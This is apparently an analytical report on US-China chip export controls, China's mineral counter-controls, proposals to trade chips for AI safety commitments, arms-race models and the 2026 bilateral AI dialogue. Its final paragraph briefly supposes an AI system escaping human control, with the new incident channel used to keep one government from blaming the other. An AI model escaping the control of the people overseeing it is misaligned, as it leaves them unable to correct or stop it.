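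| Measure | Demand on the other side | What would bring relief |
|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, 2022 | None | Nothing stated |
| Chinese minerals ban, December 2024 | None stated, but a response to chip controls | Presumably, looser chip controls |
| Chinese rare-earth licensing, 2025 | Withdraw tariffs and new export restrictions | A trade agreement |
| US tariff threat, October 2025 | Withdraw the wider rare-earth controls | The same agreement |
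| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | None on China | Nothing stated |

China's export controls helped make the United States back down, according to *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The controls were hard to ignore because China makes 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and mines about 80% of its natural graphite. But both governments made concessions at the same time, so it is hard to tell which coerced the other. The evidence that China's pressure worked is also stronger for tariffs than for chips. Trump did allow H200 sales soon after the Busan meeting, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang had been lobbying for them for months, and the ban on the company's more advanced Blackwell chips remained.

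Both sides kept their penalties in reserve. On 24 November 2026 China extended its suspension of the minerals ban by two months, to 27 January, and the wider truce runs out on 10 January. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes the analyst Bonnie Glaser as saying that the general licensing requirements and a ban on exports to American military users remain in force. An expiry date makes the threat more believable, because the ban returns if China does nothing. Short extensions resemble Schelling's small payments to the Red Cross, since neither side has to trust the other for long.

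China achieved less with a vaguer threat. On 17 November its commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" with the remote-access rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry named no countermeasure and set no deadline. The rule took effect two days later, and within a week China had extended the minerals suspension anyway. The threat may have been a bluff, or China may have meant it to deter the next restriction, as Zhao Minghao of Fudan University suggested when he told Bloomberg that Beijing keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington goes further.

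### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

The controls have made it harder for Chinese developers to get computing power, but there are several ways round them. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated before the November rule that rented foreign data centres would supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. It forecast that by the end of 2027 renting would supply nearly a third and smuggling another 7%.

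If enforcement stopped both rental and smuggling, China would lose about 40% of the computing power it would otherwise have had. If its capacity would otherwise have doubled every year, this loss would set it back about nine months. That is probably the most the new rule could do at that rate of growth, because some rental and smuggling would continue and Chinese chips would replace part of what was lost.

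In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Some arrived in August, but by then Chinese-made chips dominated the market (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The Chinese government was limiting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. Beijing's import policy had become a tighter limit on H200s than the American licences.

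The performance gap between American and Chinese models is a poor measure of what the controls achieve. It depends on algorithms as well as chips, and nobody knows how large it would have been without the controls. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which they cannot legally import. If he is right, those models are as good as they are partly because enforcement failed, and a narrow gap would not be evidence that chips are unimportant.

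None of this is evidence of restraint. A developer that trains a smaller model because it cannot get chips has been delayed, and may race as soon as it gets them. Even when Beijing refused H200s, it was choosing whose chips to use, and it gave no sign of wanting slower AI development.

### Chips as a reward

The United States could instead offer chips to developers or countries that accept safety rules. In 2024 the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposed such an arrangement, called "Chips for Peace". Countries that regulated advanced AI for safety would share in its benefits and use export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting them. The Commerce Department can already attach conditions to chip sales, as it did with the H200 licences. It could also require buyers, for example, to admit outside evaluators or report their largest training runs.

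The seller must be able to check whether a condition is being met. In an opinion piece for The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha notes that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. He thinks a limit on how fast AI improves itself would have the same problem, since a data centre training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering everyday questions. A limit on the number of chips in a declared building would be easier to inspect.

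The main objection is that selling chips gives up leverage. Suppose a chip is useful for four years and worth 1.5 a year to its buyer, who would lose 1 a year by showing restraint. If the buyer gets the chip at the start in return for promising four years of restraint, it keeps the full 6 even if it breaks the promise, and gains 4 by doing so. If it rents the same computing power a year at a time and loses access as soon as it cheats, it gains 1 but loses 1.5 for each year it cheats. Renting is therefore a better reward than a sale, but the November rule restricts rented access.

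Withholding chips can also reduce American leverage. Huang has argued that keeping American companies out of China benefits their Chinese competitors, and if China made enough good chips itself, it would have no reason to make concessions for American ones. On this view, selling chips keeps China dependent, and Miller's work on nuclear sanctions suggests that threats work better against dependent targets. But Beijing seems to agree, since it restricted H200 imports when the United States offered them. Offering chips cannot induce restraint if the Chinese government refuses them, even if Chinese companies want them.

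### Buying time or provoking haste

Supporters of chip controls hope to put the leading side far enough ahead to slow down safely. In his September essay, Amodei asks American companies to slow down while the government widens their lead over China through chip controls and tighter security. He also proposes agreements with China at four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

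Sinha objects that chip controls do nothing to change the trailing state's mind. Citing the model by Roussel and colleagues, he argues that a trailing state stops racing when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. The model's formulas support him. With the cost of a catastrophe at C = 2, two equally capable states may both pause, but a state that trails by 0.2 races even if the frontrunner pauses. However, a longer lead also reduces the benefit of racing. If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.4, the trailing state's gain from racing falls from 0.09 to 0.02, and the chance of catastrophe falls from about 6% to 1%, provided the frontrunner pauses. Controls could therefore help when one state is already behind and racing, but do harm if they open a gap between equal rivals.

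China's drive to make its own chips is only weak evidence that controls provoke the trailing side. China wanted its own chip industry before the 2022 controls, and a country can try to become self-sufficient without hurrying towards superintelligence.

Chip controls can give American developers time to slow down, but the developers may not use it that way. If the controls set China back nine months, American developers could pause for nine months and keep the lead they would have had without the controls. They could also carry on without a pause and extend their lead. Trump has said the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, the administration's name for AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His administration is therefore unlikely to ask developers to use the extra time for safety.

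### The dialogue by December 2026

The two governments have kept their talks about AI mostly apart from their dispute over chips. They held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington that month, they announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the American one says "Super Intelligence". The next exchange was due by November.

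In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides were setting up the channel and expected to exchange methods for testing models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the summit included this agreement. Xinhua reported that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's account but commits China to less.

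Neither government had publicly made anything conditional on how quickly or safely the other developed AI. Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips but did not say what China could do to change that. China's threats concerned American trade restrictions. The nearest thing to a penalty for a developer's conduct was US Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, which China's commerce ministry said had no factual basis, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*. A start-up could avoid those sanctions by not copying, however quickly it developed AI.

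The incident channel could still help if an AI system escaped control and one government suspected the other of an attack. It would do less to support a pause, because each side would learn only what the other chose to report.
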